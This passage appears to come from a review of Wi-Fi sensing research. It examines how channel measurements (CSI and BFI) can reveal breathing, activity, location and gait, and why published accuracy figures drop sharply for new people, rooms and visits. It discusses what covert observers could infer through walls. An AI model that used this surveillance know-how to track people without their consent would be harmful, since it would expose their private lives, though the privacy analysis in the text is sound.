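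Kong and Chen mention earlier breathing monitors that failed at certain positions because breathing there barely changed the signal's strength. Measuring phase helps because phase changes most when strength changes least. Another antenna or pair of devices can also help, since their blind spots are usually elsewhere. This dependence on position is one reason why moving a router a few centimetres can greatly affect attempts to infer a PIN.

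### Too few measurements a second

According to Naotunna and colleagues, most of the signal fluctuation caused by human movement is between 10 and 35 cycles a second. Tracing the fastest fluctuations requires at least two measurements per cycle, or 70 a second. Kong and Chen collected CSI at up to 500 measurements a second, but LeakyBeam's main test had only 9 to 17 BFI reports a second, which is far too few.

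Sampling too slowly does worse than leave gaps, because it can make a fast ripple look like a slow one. A receiver that takes 17 evenly spaced measurements a second sees a ripple of 35 cycles a second as one of 1 cycle a second:

$$|35 - 2\times 17| = 1$$

Ripples of 16 and 18 cycles a second look the same. Real reports are also unevenly spaced because their timing depends on traffic, and *Path to Diversity* lists this irregularity as one of the main obstacles to following a movement continuously with BFI.

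This limit affects tracing a movement much more than recognising one. Tom's Hardware reports that Todt and colleagues identified walkers almost as accurately when beamforming reports were requested far less often. To tell apart people who have already been recorded, a classifier needs only some consistent difference between them, and several seconds of walking can provide that even when no single step is traceable. But a finger tap lasting a third of a second would give only about three reports at ten a second.

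### Errors the receiver adds

The clock mismatch described earlier rotates the phase of the whole measurement. Errors in detecting when a packet starts affect distance estimates more. A 10-nanosecond error makes the phase slope across the subcarriers just as it would if every route had changed length by 3 metres, and the error varies from packet to packet. *Path to Diversity* gives median distance errors above 3 metres for standard methods with separate devices, and about 1.4 metres for a device that sends and receives using one clock. The drawback of such a device is that it receives its own transmission 80 to 100 dB (a hundred million to ten billion times) more strongly than the reflections.

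The available corrections also discard information. Subtracting the slope removes the distance information too. Dividing one antenna's measurement by another's removes the errors they share, along with the absolute strength and phase. This works only if the antennas share their errors, an assumption Kong and Chen found unreliable with newer equipment. In one of their tests at 2 metres, the average distance error was more than 1.5 metres after such a division, but stayed below 0.4 metres when they used the strongest fixed route as the reference instead.

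Signal strength measurements also contain errors, because automatic gain control adjusts a receiver's amplification to suit the incoming signal. Each adjustment scales the whole channel estimate, including its ripple. Portner, Gringoli and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Story*, fed identical signals by cable to eight receivers of six models and varied the strength smoothly. Measurements from a laboratory radio without gain control followed the change closely. Those from some commercial receivers changed in steps, and in others the adjustments looked like random noise.

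They then tested how this affects an activity recogniser. One volunteer performed seven activities in an office, with an empty room as an eighth category. All the receivers shared one antenna, so they received the same signal. Models tested on the receiver that supplied their training data did well, with around 95% accuracy for several devices. A model trained on the laboratory radio scored below 60% on every other device and only 20% on one, where guessing would give 12.5%. Correcting for gain recovered up to 75% of the lost accuracy, so this part of domain shift looks fairly manageable, at least for large movements.

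The effect also undermines the common shortcut of making extra training data by adding random noise to clean recordings. *CSI Simulation* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) compared such data with recordings from six commercial receivers under deliberate radio interference. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, interference detectors trained on real recordings scored 0.967, those trained with simple added noise scored 0.522, and those trained on a simulation that reproduced the receivers' distortions scored 0.904.

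The rounding in BFI hides any change too small to move an angle to the next permitted value. *Path to Diversity* describes BFI as steadier than CSI partly for this reason, but the rounding can hide very slight movements as well as jitter.

### How quickly distance weakens the trace

A receiver may get an excellent signal from the router that carries almost no trace of a person. Wang, Niu and colleagues proposed the sensing-signal-to-noise ratio (SSNR) in *Placement Matters* to measure that trace. Wang, Ge and Ho (2024) described how SSNR depends on distance in *Wall-Proximity Matters*.

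Power spreads over a sphere as it travels. The power that reaches each square metre at the person is $P_T G_T / 4\pi r_T^2$, where $P_T$ is the transmitted power and $G_T$ the gain of the transmitting antenna. The body reflects it as if it had an area $\sigma$, the reflection spreads over a second sphere, and the receiving antenna collects what falls on its own effective area $A_R$. The power of the reflection is therefore

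$$P_d = \frac{P_T G_T}{4\pi r_T^2}\;\sigma\;\frac{A_R}{4\pi r_R^2}$$

The direct signal spreads only once:

$$P_s = \frac{P_T G_T A_R}{4\pi r_D^2}$$

The model takes the interference to be $\gamma P_s + b$. The part $\gamma P_s$ grows with the direct signal, and $b$ is a constant background. When $b$ is small enough to ignore,

$$\text{SSNR} = \frac{P_d}{\gamma P_s + b} \approx \frac{\sigma}{4\pi\gamma}\cdot\frac{r_D^2}{r_T^2\,r_R^2}$$

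Suppose the devices are 4 metres apart and a person moves from 3 metres to 6 metres away from both. The distance term falls sixteenfold, from $16/81$ to $16/1296$, which is a loss of 12 dB. (At 2 metres from both, the person would be on the direct line, where they block the signal and this formula fails.) *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* (2023), about the amendment that adds sensing to the Wi-Fi standard, gives 10 or 13 dB as the usual minimum signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a target. A ratio of 20 dB at 3 metres would fall to 8 dB at 6 metres, too low to detect the person by either minimum.

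Because the two distances multiply, a person beside either device is much easier to sense than one midway between them. Standing 1 metre from the laptop and 4.5 metres from the router gives four times the ratio of standing 3 metres from both. If a hand reflects a sixteenth as much power as a torso, it has to be at half the torso's distance from both devices to give the same ratio.

Moving the devices apart increases the $r_D^2$ in the numerator and helps at first, because it weakens the direct signal and the interference that comes with it. Once the direct signal is weak, $b$ is no longer negligible, and Wang, Ge and Ho note that the area a pair can cover grows and then shrinks as the devices move apart. Wang, Guo and Ho, who extend both this model and the Fresnel model to crowds, point out that both were built for a single person and a single pair of devices.

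### Walls

Glass and plasterboard typically weaken a Wi-Fi signal by a few decibels, while thick or reinforced concrete can weaken it by tens of decibels. Each 10 dB is a tenfold loss of power. How much of that loss affects sensing depends on where the devices are.

With the router indoors and a listener outside who measures CSI, the direct signal and the reflection both cross the wall. If the wall lets through a fraction $a$ of the power, the ratio becomes

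$$\text{SSNR} = \frac{a\,P_d}{a\,\gamma P_s + b}$$

When $b$ is small, $a$ cancels and the wall hardly matters. Suppose that without the wall the interference $\gamma P_s$ is 100 times $b$. A 10 dB wall then lowers the ratio by only 0.4 dB, but a 30 dB wall lowers it by about 10 dB. Greater distance has much the same effect. It lowers the ratio little until the constant background $b$ dominates, and then each further decibel of loss weakens the person's trace relative to that background by about one decibel.

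Walls and distance obscure fine movements first because their signals are closest to the noise. A walking adult's signal might lose 10 dB and remain obvious, but the same loss would hide a hand movement that was barely detectable to begin with. A receiver can detect the faint rhythm of breathing by combining thirty seconds of measurements, but it can't do the same for a keystroke, which happens only once. LeakyBeam avoids the signal loss through walls because it reads digital reports that a device has already computed indoors.

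The listener's own surroundings are also a nuisance. Take a listener 10 metres from the router, an occupant 3 metres from the router and 10 metres from the listener, and a passer-by 1 metre from the listener and 10 metres from the router. For bodies that reflect equally, the passer-by's trace is nine times as strong:

$$\frac{(3\times 10)^2}{(10\times 1)^2} = 9$$

This fits the finding by Xiao and colleagues that a CSI attack from outside mistook people in the street for people in the house.

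A wall near the router can help with sensing. The router's signal reaches a person both directly and by way of the wall, producing two reflected signals that may reinforce each other or partly cancel. If the one that comes by way of the wall has a quarter of the other's power, their combined power ranges from 0.25 to 2.25 times that of the stronger signal alone. With well-chosen positions, Wang, Ge and Ho improved the accuracy of counting stationary people by 11.2%. They warn that the same arrangement can make a system more sensitive to movement on the far side of the wall, so a household that places its router for better motion alerts could pick up more of its neighbours' movements.

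### Through-wall experiments, 2013 to 2026

Fadel Adib and Dina Katabi's Wi-Vi (2013) used the hardest arrangement, with the transmitter and receiver on the same side of the wall. A reflection from someone in the room has to cross the wall twice, while the wall's own reflection comes straight back and can drown it out. Adib and Katabi used two transmitting antennas whose signals cancelled at the receiver when reflected from stationary objects, leaving mainly the reflections from moving bodies. Wi-Vi could count people in a closed room, follow their relative positions and recognise simple gestures. But it was a purpose-built radio that controlled its own transmissions, and someone listening to another person's router doesn't have that control.

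Putting the devices on opposite sides of a room avoids the strong reflection from the wall. In one test in *Crowd Counting Through Walls Using WiFi* (2017), one, three, five, seven or nine people walked around a closed classroom of 6.3 by 7.8 metres, with both devices outside its walls, which were about 20 cm thick. The system estimated the number of walkers accurately, but it gave only a total, which is much easier to produce than nine separate tracks.

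XModal-ID (2019), by Korany, Karanam, Cai and Mostofi, used Wi-Fi to check whether a person walking in one place was the same person shown walking in a video filmed elsewhere. It simulated the Wi-Fi signal that the walker in the video would have produced, then compared it with the real signal. Over 2,256 pairs involving eight people, it was right 85% of the time. Three of the five areas where Wi-Fi was measured were behind walls. The method needed video of the person walking but no earlier Wi-Fi recording of them, and both Wi-Fi devices belonged to the researchers.

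Naotunna and colleagues have since worked without controlling the transmitter, using whatever packets a router happened to send. In their example, the router and receiver stood about 8 metres apart in two offices divided by a wall, and a person crossed the line between them four times in a minute. The system split the fluctuations into components, some of which showed the crossings clearly while others obscured them. Choosing components separately for each recording produced fewer false detections than always using the same ones. The system detected only whether someone had crossed, and crossing the direct line is about the easiest movement to detect.

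Of these results, Kong and Chen's are the strongest for small movements. In a car park, with the devices 60 cm apart, they measured the breathing of a seated person 20 metres away with an error below half a breath a minute. Two earlier methods were off by more than 1.3 and 1.75 breaths a minute at the same distance. By the formula above, the reflection at 20 metres has a ten-thousandth of the SSNR it has at 2 metres. They also put the transmitter in one bedroom of a flat and the receiver in the next, and the average error stayed below about 0.3 breaths a minute. Their equipment sent a fast, steady stream of packets over a 160 MHz channel, and the person sat still.

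## Recognising activity and location, and why test scores mislead

An activity recogniser's reported accuracy depends heavily on which labelled recordings researchers keep back for the test. FuseFi, for example, scored 96.9% when the same people appeared in the training and test data, and 41.6% when the people in the test were new.

### From a recording to one label

For *FuseFi*, Dong, Yang and Srivastava (2026) recorded eight volunteers in one office. Each volunteer spent two minutes on each of six activities: walking, running, boxing, waving, sitting and circling an arm. The researchers sent no extra packets for sensing. Two phones streamed video, and FuseFi used CSI from whatever the access point transmitted. Cutting the recordings into four-second windows gave 8 × 6 × 30 = 1,440 labelled examples.

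Each input window is a time series with irregular gaps, because the access point transmits only when it has data to send. The first stage reduces noise by rescaling each measurement so that changes in transmitted power or receiver gain don't look like movement, discarding outliers, and thinning out bursts of nearly identical measurements. Without the rescaling, accuracy fell from 96.9% to 92.7%.

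Noise reduction can remove evidence too. Many recognisers subtract the fixed part of the channel, which contains much of the room's effect on the signal. A person sitting still also contributes to the fixed part, much as furniture does. Jiang and colleagues warn that subtracting it may also filter out slow movements and posture.

In the second stage, the system extracts features, which are patterns in the signal that help distinguish activities. Researchers sometimes choose the features themselves, such as the speeds at which parts of the body move, but FuseFi's neural network learns its own. For each window, it computes a weighted average of the measurements at each of a fixed number of moments, with weights adjusted during training. The output is therefore the same size whether the window contains 40 measurements or 400.

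Finally, the network gives each activity $k$ a score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{z_j}}$$

The activity with the highest probability becomes the label. Since the six probabilities add up to 1, an activity outside the list still gets one of the six labels, possibly with high confidence.

### Why large movements survive a poor signal

*A survey on CSI-based Wi-Fi sensing datasets and models* (Guarino, Carra and colleagues, 2026) divides behaviour recognition into coarse tasks, which involve the whole body, and fine tasks, which involve the hands or fingers. Recognising walking, falling or sitting down is a coarse task.

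A walker's torso and legs cause ripples in the signal throughout the walk. A fall produces a short burst of fast ripples and then very little. Sitting down produces a similar but gentler burst, after which the person changes the signal mainly by breathing and fidgeting. To tell which room someone is in, a model can use which devices' signals the person disturbs most and how a body in each room changes the overall pattern of reflections.

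A torso reflects far more power than a hand, and four seconds of walking contain several steps, so a recogniser can work with many measurements missing. When Dong and colleagues kept only beacons, the short announcements that an access point broadcasts about ten times a second, FuseFi was still 84.4% accurate. Ten measurements a second are too few to trace a walker's ripples, but the model only has to distinguish six activities. In a simulation of sparse traffic with measurements at regular intervals, accuracy was 85.2% with nine-tenths of them missing, about the same as with half missing. It fell to 73.7% when nine-tenths were missing and the timing was very irregular. These tests used people who were already in the training data, so they measure only the effect of missing and irregularly timed measurements.

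Fall detection seems to be more fragile, probably because falls are so brief. In *CSI-Bench*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on falls and ordinary movements by 17 people. Accuracy was 95% to 98% in easy conditions, 62% to 78% at a medium level that included interference from fans, and 63% to 69% at a hard level that included low-quality CSI. Always answering "no fall" would have been right for about 59% of the whole dataset. The seven models still scored 92% to 95% overall because the medium and hard groups were small.

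The same models did much better at detecting whether a sleeping person was in the room, perhaps because breathing, unlike a fall, repeats throughout a recording. They scored above 96% at every level of difficulty, though only three people in three homes took part.

A test set also fixes how common each event is. Falls made up 41% of the examples in CSI-Bench, but they are rare in a real home. A detector that wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary five-second windows would raise about 22 false alarms per hour of movement.

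### When the test person is new

To get the 96.9% result, Dong and colleagues pooled all 1,440 windows and drew the test set at random. After they had set some more aside for tuning, 64% of the windows remained for training. For a test window from the middle of a recording, the chance that the window just before or just after it was in the training data was therefore

$$1 - 0.36^2 \approx 87\%$$

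A neighbouring window shows the same person in the same place, doing the same activity a few seconds earlier or later. A model can therefore score well by matching each test window to training windows from the same recording, even if it has learned nothing about walking in general.

Random division is common in this field, but the paper warns that the 96.9% "should not be interpreted as subject-independent performance". To measure performance on new people, the researchers used a leave-one-subject-out test. They trained the model on seven volunteers, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this until every volunteer had been left out once. Average accuracy was 41.6%. Guessing among six activities would give 16.7%, so the model had learned something that carried over to new people, but it still mislabelled most windows.

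The drop also occurs on another dataset and with another model. On WiFall-Action, a public dataset of ten people, FuseFi fell from 89.6% to 43.2%, and CSI-BERT2, a much larger model, fell from 88.1% to 40.1%.

Some of the drop in the leave-one-subject-out test may come from differences in people's build and in how they wave or run, which seven volunteers can only sample narrowly. But each volunteer's recordings may also come from a separate session, where interference and other conditions may have differed. If so, the test changes both the person and the session, and some of the drop may have little to do with the person.

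### What two minutes of labels can do

Dong and colleagues then supplied five labelled four-second windows of each of the six activities for each new person, a total of 120 seconds of data per person. They kept the learned features fixed and retrained only the final step, which turns features into labels. Accuracy rose to 91.3%, and to 94.7% with ten windows per activity.

The size of the improvement suggests that the model's features already separated the new person's activities from one another. The model had been giving them the wrong labels, and a few examples were enough to correct that.

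The study recorded each person doing each activity only once, for two minutes, so the labelled windows and the test windows came from the same recordings. The model therefore learned from the labels about that session as well as about that person. The experiment did not test whether labels collected on one day would still work on another.

Labels are the hardest part for a covert observer to obtain. A radio can collect any amount of unlabelled signal, but somebody has to know when the person was waving and when they were boxing. A stranger outside could find that out only by watching, and Wi-Fi adds little while the person is in view. Someone who shares the home can watch easily, and a company that runs a sensing service could ask its customers what they were doing when an alert arrived. The 91.3% result is therefore more worrying as a measure of what an insider or a service provider could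 do than of what a passer-by could.

An observer without labels can still try to adapt a model to a new setting. *WiTTA-Bench*, a benchmark for this kind of adaptation, covers 20 methods that use only unlabelled recordings from the new setting. These methods can bring a model's features closer to the new signals, but the observer can't use them to confirm that a pattern classified as "sitting" comes from somebody sitting.

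### A warning from 2023

Researchers had good evidence of the problem before FuseFi. In *Exposing the CSI*, Cominelli, Gringoli and Restuccia (2023) tested SHARP, a published recogniser, on new recordings. Its developers had reported that it worked across people and rooms with an average accuracy of 95%. Three people took part in the new test, and one of them performed the activities in all three rooms: a laboratory, a cluttered office and a large hall. The researchers recorded twelve activities, each for 80 seconds at a time.

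When training and testing used the same person and room, SHARP's best accuracy was almost 90% on the five categories its developers had used: walking, running, jumping, sitting and an empty room. Nearly all the errors were between walking and running, and merging those two into one category raised accuracy to about 100%. With all twelve activities, accuracy was still above 60% in the best configuration, compared with about 8% for guessing. Some confusions made sense, such as waving with wiping, but others, such as clapping with squatting, were harder to explain.

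Wider channels improved these scores very little. That fits the physics in the previous section. Channel width governs how well a receiver can separate routes of different lengths, but the activities differ mostly in speed and rhythm, which a narrow channel can also capture. The effect of width varied by room, as accuracy fell in the small office when the channel widened but rose in the hall.

Accuracy dropped by almost the same amount for a new person as for the same person in the same room a few hours or a day later, although nobody had moved the devices. This is some evidence that part of FuseFi's drop reflects the session, and that labels from one day may be less useful the next.

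In a new room, SHARP did only slightly better than guessing even in the best cases, which contradicts its developers' results. Cominelli and colleagues suggest that the original rooms were all about the same size, whereas theirs varied greatly. If so, the earlier test used new rooms that were too similar to reveal the weakness.

### Ordinary homes

Most of these recordings come from offices and laboratories, where volunteers perform activities on request. Zhu and colleagues built CSI-Bench to be closer to daily life. It contains 461 hours of CSI from 35 people in 26 places, mostly houses and flats, and from 16 types of consumer device that the participants put wherever they liked.

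Those totals cover seven tasks, and the part on activities is much smaller. It covers six people in six homes doing five activities: walking, running, jumping, waving and sitting still. In familiar conditions, a model trained only on activities was 75.4% accurate, and a version also trained on two other tasks reached 88.1%. Accuracy was 54.7% for a new person, 54.9% in a new home and 61.8% on new types of device. Guessing would give 20%. The best of the seven models reached about 59% for a new person or home.

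These figures are above chance, but the researchers held out only one person and one home. Another household could easily have given a result ten points higher or lower, and the small error margins in the paper reflect only the variation between repeated training runs on the same data.

By comparison, several models identified the room a person was in with 99% to 100% accuracy, even with two people at home or poor signals, but every home in the test had also supplied training data. The signal pattern a model learns for someone in a particular kitchen depends on that kitchen's walls and the positions of the devices around it, so these scores don't show how well the models would work in a new home.

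Results from a related task suggest that little of this would transfer. The models had to judge whether a person was 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 metres from a device. Accuracy was between 78% and 86% in familiar conditions but about 30% in a new home, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Identifying people raises a similar difficulty. A model told the six people apart with 99.5% accuracy in familiar conditions, but with 59.9% accuracy on new types of device. The paper gives no identification score for a new home, so it is unclear how far the model recognised the people rather than their homes.

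### Small datasets and missing code

Researchers can test a model on new rooms only if they recorded in several. Among the public datasets that Guarino and colleagues reviewed, about half come from a single environment and the most varied covers five. Most have between three and ten participants, and a few have only one. With three participants, a leave-one-subject-out test trains the model on two people. Few of the datasets include recording dates, which makes it hard to measure how quickly a model goes out of date.

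The survey also asked whether other researchers could repeat the published work. It set four conditions:

- The paper names the tool that extracted the CSI.
- The data are public.
- The paper describes the algorithm well enough for someone else to program it.
- The code is public.

Very few papers met all four criteria, so the survey accepted any that met two. It still left out 29 papers for lack of information, although other researchers had cited and reviewed them extensively.

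Released code is often incomplete. Some projects include the code that trains the new model but omit the code that trained the older models it is reported to beat. Others leave out part of the evaluation. Readers then can't check whether all the models received the same data and preparation, or exactly how the researchers divided the recordings. Two of the survey's five authors also worked on *Exposing the CSI*, so the survey isn't entirely independent of that paper, but others can easily check its counts of people, rooms and missing files.

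This means that for many of the published scores, nobody outside the original team has been able to find out what happens when the person or the room changes. It doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

### Training on many datasets at once

An obvious remedy for small datasets is to combine them, as Jiang and colleagues did with 14. They hid 80% of each recording and trained a model to fill in the missing parts, which requires no activity labels. They then trained it further on labelled examples from one dataset and tested it on people or rooms that were not in the data for either training stage.

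The hardest of their tests used XRF55, a dataset with 55 activities, where guessing would be right less than 2% of the time. An ordinary model was 76.4% accurate in familiar conditions but only 6.8% accurate in a new room. Pretraining raised accuracy in the new room to 19.8%, which is about eleven times better than guessing but still means the model was wrong about four times out of five.

| Recordings | Activities | Familiar conditions | New person | New room or home |
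|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 6 | 96.9% | 41.6% | Not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues | 5 | 75.4–88.1% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| XRF55, ordinary training (Jiang and colleagues) | 55 | 76.4% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| XRF55, with pretraining (Jiang and colleagues) | 55 | 77.6% | 31.1% | 19.8% |

The rows use different lists of activities, so scores are best compared across each row. The two XRF55 rows also show that a test in familiar conditions can hide an improvement. Pretraining added only 1.2 points in familiar conditions but 13 points in a new room. On a set of hand gestures, the models with and without pretraining both scored 91.5% in familiar conditions, but pretraining raised accuracy from 54.7% to 67.5% for new people and from 33.5% to 41.2% in a new room.

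More recently, Chen, Ou and Zhu (2026) reported much higher scores on a different kind of test in *The Universal Language of CSI*. They trained one shared model on ten datasets covering activities, gestures, falls, identity and crowd size. The datasets came from different devices and rooms, and their labels were incompatible because researchers have no common definition of each gesture. Chen, Ou and Zhu therefore gave each dataset its own small front end, which converts its recordings into a common form, and its own final step, which produces its labels.

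After further training on each dataset, the model averaged 91.06%, compared with 79.01% for a network of the same general type without the shared training. This is a real gain, but each test followed training on labelled examples from the same dataset. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used only 1% of the labels in a large gesture dataset, taken from the same scenarios as the test, and the shared model again did best. The dataset has 213,614 recordings, so 1% would be about 2,100 labelled examples, while a stranger outside an unfamiliar house has none. They say their model generalises strongly to new environments, but they give no accuracy for an environment without labels.

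Combined training improves recognisers and reduces the number of labels they need. But where researchers have published results for unseen rooms, they remain far below the scores under familiar conditions.

### Who could expect the high scores

The high scores are most relevant to an observer working in conditions like those of the familiar-conditions test, such as an internet provider that offers motion sensing. Its router stays in one place, the same household lives around it for years, and customers may tell the service which device is in which room. With that information, room-level tracking of one or two people is probably realistic, although the model would need updating when somebody rearranged the furniture.

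Such records could do harm without fine detail. A log of someone moving between the bedroom and the bathroom five times a night may reveal an illness. A change in when a second person arrives and leaves may reveal a relationship. Confusing walking with running would hardly affect either inference. Some coarse inferences don't require training data from the home, as LeakyBeam showed for occupancy.

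The same scores are a poor guide to what a stranger could learn about activities in a house they have never entered. The room, people and devices would all be new, while the published tests usually change one of these at a time. Most homes also contain more than one person, and most recognisers are designed for only one moving person. On WiMANS, a dataset in which several people act at once, the ordinary model that Jiang and colleagues trained was only 47.8% accurate even in familiar conditions.

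Recording for longer would not necessarily solve the stranger's problem. Random errors tend to average out over time, but many errors in a new home come from its layout and its occupants' habits, which stay the same. If a model misclassifies one person's cooking as waving, it will probably do so every evening.

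## Recognising people by how they walk

In a 2025 study of an attack called BFId, Todt and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany report that a model trained on BFI identified the right walker out of 161 people in 99.5% of tests. *MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people came back to the laboratory months later, the method identified the right person about 1% of the time.

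### What a walk leaves in the signal

Gait, the way a person walks, depends on limb length, weight and habit. It can therefore serve as a biometric, a trait of the body or behaviour that helps tell people apart. In *XGait*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it distinctive and relatively stable. A Wi-Fi receiver can measure gait as a person walks past, without the cooperation that taking a fingerprint usually needs.

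A walker's torso moves fairly steadily, but the feet stop and start. Each foot rests on the ground for about 60% of a stride and covers the whole distance in the other 40%, so its average speed while swinging is 1/0.4 = 2.5 times the torso's. If the torso makes the signal ripple 35 times a second, as in the earlier example, a swinging foot adds a much fainter ripple that averages about 88 times a second and comes and goes with each step.

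Researchers often plot these ripples as a spectrogram, a graph of each frequency's strength over time. The torso appears as a strong band and the legs as weaker spikes above it. The band gives the walking speed $v$, the spikes give the number of steps per second $r$, and $v/r$ is the length of a step. Someone who walks at 1.4 metres per second and takes 1.9 steps per second has a step of about 74 cm. Two people may differ in these numbers, or in how much their torsos speed up and slow down within each step.

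The same walk in a different direction produces a different spectrogram. Height, build and clothing also affect the signal. Some earlier systems told people apart while they stood or sat still. *MultiGait* warns that it is often unclear how much, if at all, a "gait" recogniser relies on gait.

### Small groups, mostly

Todt and colleagues list 24 earlier studies that identified people from CSI, most of them by their walk. Reported accuracies range from 75.7% to 99.7%. Half of the studies tested 14 people or fewer, and five tested exactly six. Only CrossSense, in 2018, tested more than 50 people, reporting 80% accuracy for 100.

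Recognition gets harder as the group grows because the model has more pairs of people to tell apart. Six people form 15 pairs, while 161 people form 12,880. FreeSense, a system from 2016, had a reported accuracy of 88.9% for six people. *MultiGait* rebuilt FreeSense and reports accuracy of 63% to 92% for six people, depending on the viewpoint, but only 19% to 35% for all 199 people in its data.

Private recordings have made such checks difficult. *WhoFi* (2025), another CSI identification system, uses a public dataset for this reason. Public datasets of walkers also tend to be small, and many contain only straight or other fixed paths. Xu and colleagues recorded more than 22,000 walks by 27 people in a laboratory, a home and a meeting room, including curved paths and turns. They collected Wi-Fi and sound reflections at the same time, and found Wi-Fi better for following walkers and sound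 better for identifying them.

### The BFId study

Todt and colleagues recruited 197 people with an average age of 23. Each walked back and forth along the same path in five ways: normally, fast, with a backpack, carrying a crate of bottles and through a turnstile. The team recorded 40 normal walks per person and 20 in each of the other four ways. They forbade baggy clothes, skirts, dresses and heels because these might have hidden the gait. Technical faults spoiled some recordings, which left 161 people with usable BFI and 170 with usable CSI.

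A normal walk produced about 40 BFI reports or 1,241 CSI measurements. The researchers fed these almost unprocessed into a fairly simple neural network that reads measurements in order and keeps a running memory of them. They left out the elaborate signal processing of earlier systems to find out what an attacker without radio expertise could do. The network's last step assigns the walk to one of the people in the training data.

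In the main test, the network trained on 80% of the normal walks and was tested on the other 20%. Across five different splits, it correctly identified the walker an average of 99.5% of the time with BFI and 82.4% with CSI. Random guessing would be correct about 0.6% of the time.

Identification from BFI needed little training data. In an appendix, the researchers reversed the split, training on 20% of the walks, or about eight per person, and testing on the rest. BFI accuracy stayed above 90%, while CSI accuracy fell to 28%.

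### Why the compressed measurement scored higher

The researchers had expected CSI to perform better, because BFI is less detailed and arrives less often. Compression may remove noise, but they also point out that each BFI report in their study held more numbers than a CSI measurement. A BFI report held 740, with ten angles for each of 74 frequencies, while a CSI measurement held 212, covering 53 subcarriers and two antennas. If the larger number of values explains the result, detail at each moment matters more for identification than frequent measurements.

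The comparison was uneven, though. The BFI came from a 160 MHz channel, while the researchers used only the CSI measurements with 53 subcarriers, about what an older-style 20 MHz transmission provides. They set aside the roughly 16% of CSI measurements that had 2,025 subcarriers.

The choice of network mattered at least as much. LW-WiID, a 2021 model designed for CSI, beat BFId's CSI score on the same recordings. In *MultiGait* it identified people from CSI with 97.9% to 99.6% accuracy, while BFId scored 97.2% to 99.3% from BFI. The 17-point gap therefore seems to reflect a simple network that performed poorly on CSI, so it is weak evidence that BFI contains more information about the person walking. BFI's clearer advantage for a covert observer is that it is easier to collect.

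Todt and colleagues also deleted more and more BFI reports, evenly through each walk, and retrained the network each time. Accuracy fell only slightly. It fell more with CSI, although halving the number of measurements to about 620 raised it slightly, perhaps because the network loses information from the start of a long recording. Todt and colleagues conclude that asking devices for feedback less often would be a weak defence.

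This is a little odd for a system that supposedly recognises gait. Ten reports a second are already too few to trace the signal changes a walker causes, and using fewer makes the problem worse. The network was probably using something steadier than the swing of the legs.

### Four viewpoints and five ways of walking

The study recorded every walk from four device positions. People walked parallel to the line between the access point and the first device. They walked across the line to the second and third devices, one at hip height and the other at 2.1 metres. The fourth device was in the next room. Identification from BFI was reliable at all four positions, though slightly less so from the next room.

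In each of those tests, the training walks and the test walks were recorded from the same position. When the researchers trained on the parallel position and tested on any of the others, accuracy was below 5%. The best result between different positions came from the two devices mounted one above the other, where a network trained on BFI from the lower device identified the right person just over 25% of the time using BFI from the upper one. With CSI, accuracy between those two devices was still below 5%.

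Todt and colleagues had predicted this failure. A body changes the signal's path to one device differently from its path to another, so there is no reason to expect a pattern learned from one to appear in the other. To recognise a target from every viewpoint, an observer needs labelled recordings of that person from each one.

Changing how people walked reduced accuracy less. A network trained only on normal walking still identified people reliably from BFI in all four other styles, though somewhat less well when they hurried or went through the turnstile. With CSI, accuracy was 50% to 60% for the backpack and the crate and around 10% for the fast walk and the turnstile, the two styles that most change how the legs move. This pattern suggests that the CSI network recognises gait. Because BFI accuracy held up better across styles, it is less clear that the BFI network does too.

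### What an empty room can rule out

Each person made all their walks in a single visit of up to an hour, so anything else peculiar to that visit, such as a slightly shifted antenna or the person's shoes, could have helped the network recognise them. The random split also had the same weakness as FuseFi's, because about 96% of test walks from the middle of a series had a neighbouring walk in the training data.

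The researchers tested whether the network had learned to recognise the state of the room instead of the person. They ran the trained network on 45-second recordings of the empty room, made before participants came in. If it had learned the state of the room, it should have picked the person who came just before or just after. One of those people was among its top two guesses 2.34% of the time, about as often as random guessing would produce. Two random guesses out of 161 would include one particular person about 1.2% of the time, and most of these recordings had two acceptable answers.

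This makes it unlikely that the network was relying on the background alone. But a recording of an empty room can't show whether the network used people's shoes or clothes, or the way a body interacts with one exact arrangement of antennas and furniture, which may differ slightly the next day. The network had also trained only on walks, so its output for a recording without a walker is hard to interpret. It might have used traces of the visit whenever somebody was walking and still produced nearly random output when nobody was.

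The other splits in the appendix change only how many walks are used for training. The training and test walks still come from the same visit, so these splits don't settle the matter.

### The second visit

The researchers listed long-term robustness as an open question in their 2025 paper. For *MultiGait*, they recorded 199 people in November 2024 and invited them back in February and March 2025. Thirty-six came twice and 28 came three times. The BFId data probably came from the first round as well, since the month, the five ways of walking and nearly all the numbers match.

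Cameras and other sensors recorded the same walks, so the researchers can compare the sensors directly. In the first test, training and test walks came from one visit. In the second, the researchers kept the whole second round of recordings for testing and trained on the others. The ranges below cover the four viewpoints. Guessing among 199 people would be right 0.5% of the time.

| Sensor and recognition model | Same visit | Unseen visit |
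|---|---|---|
| Video camera (GaitBase) | 99.8–100% | 58.6–73.2% |
| Depth camera (GaitBase) | 100% | 65.0–76.7% |
| Lidar, which measures distance with a laser (LidarGait) | 99.7–100% | 74.3–78.4% |
| Wi-Fi CSI (LW-WiID) | 97.9–99.6% | 0.1–2.1% |
| Wi-Fi CSI (BFId) | 83.8–87.9% | 0.2–1.9% |
| Wi-Fi BFI (BFId) | 97.2–99.3% | 0.7–1.2% |

Every sensor lost accuracy on the unseen visit, and Wi-Fi lost practically all of it. The participants' walk and build can't have changed beyond recognition, because the cameras still identified most of them. The paper prints identical figures for LW-WiID and another CSI model on that visit, which looks like a copying error, but the other Wi-Fi models did just as badly.

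The researchers suspect that the cause is the design of the networks. Most of the Wi-Fi models are trained to match a recording directly to a name, and nothing in that training pushes them to separate features of the person from features of the day. Most of the camera models are trained to determine whether two recordings show the same person. FreeSense is some evidence against this explanation, since it compares recordings with one another and still scored under 2%, but it had also done badly within a single visit. The task was also easier for the camera and lidar models, because the researchers had removed the background from their recordings.

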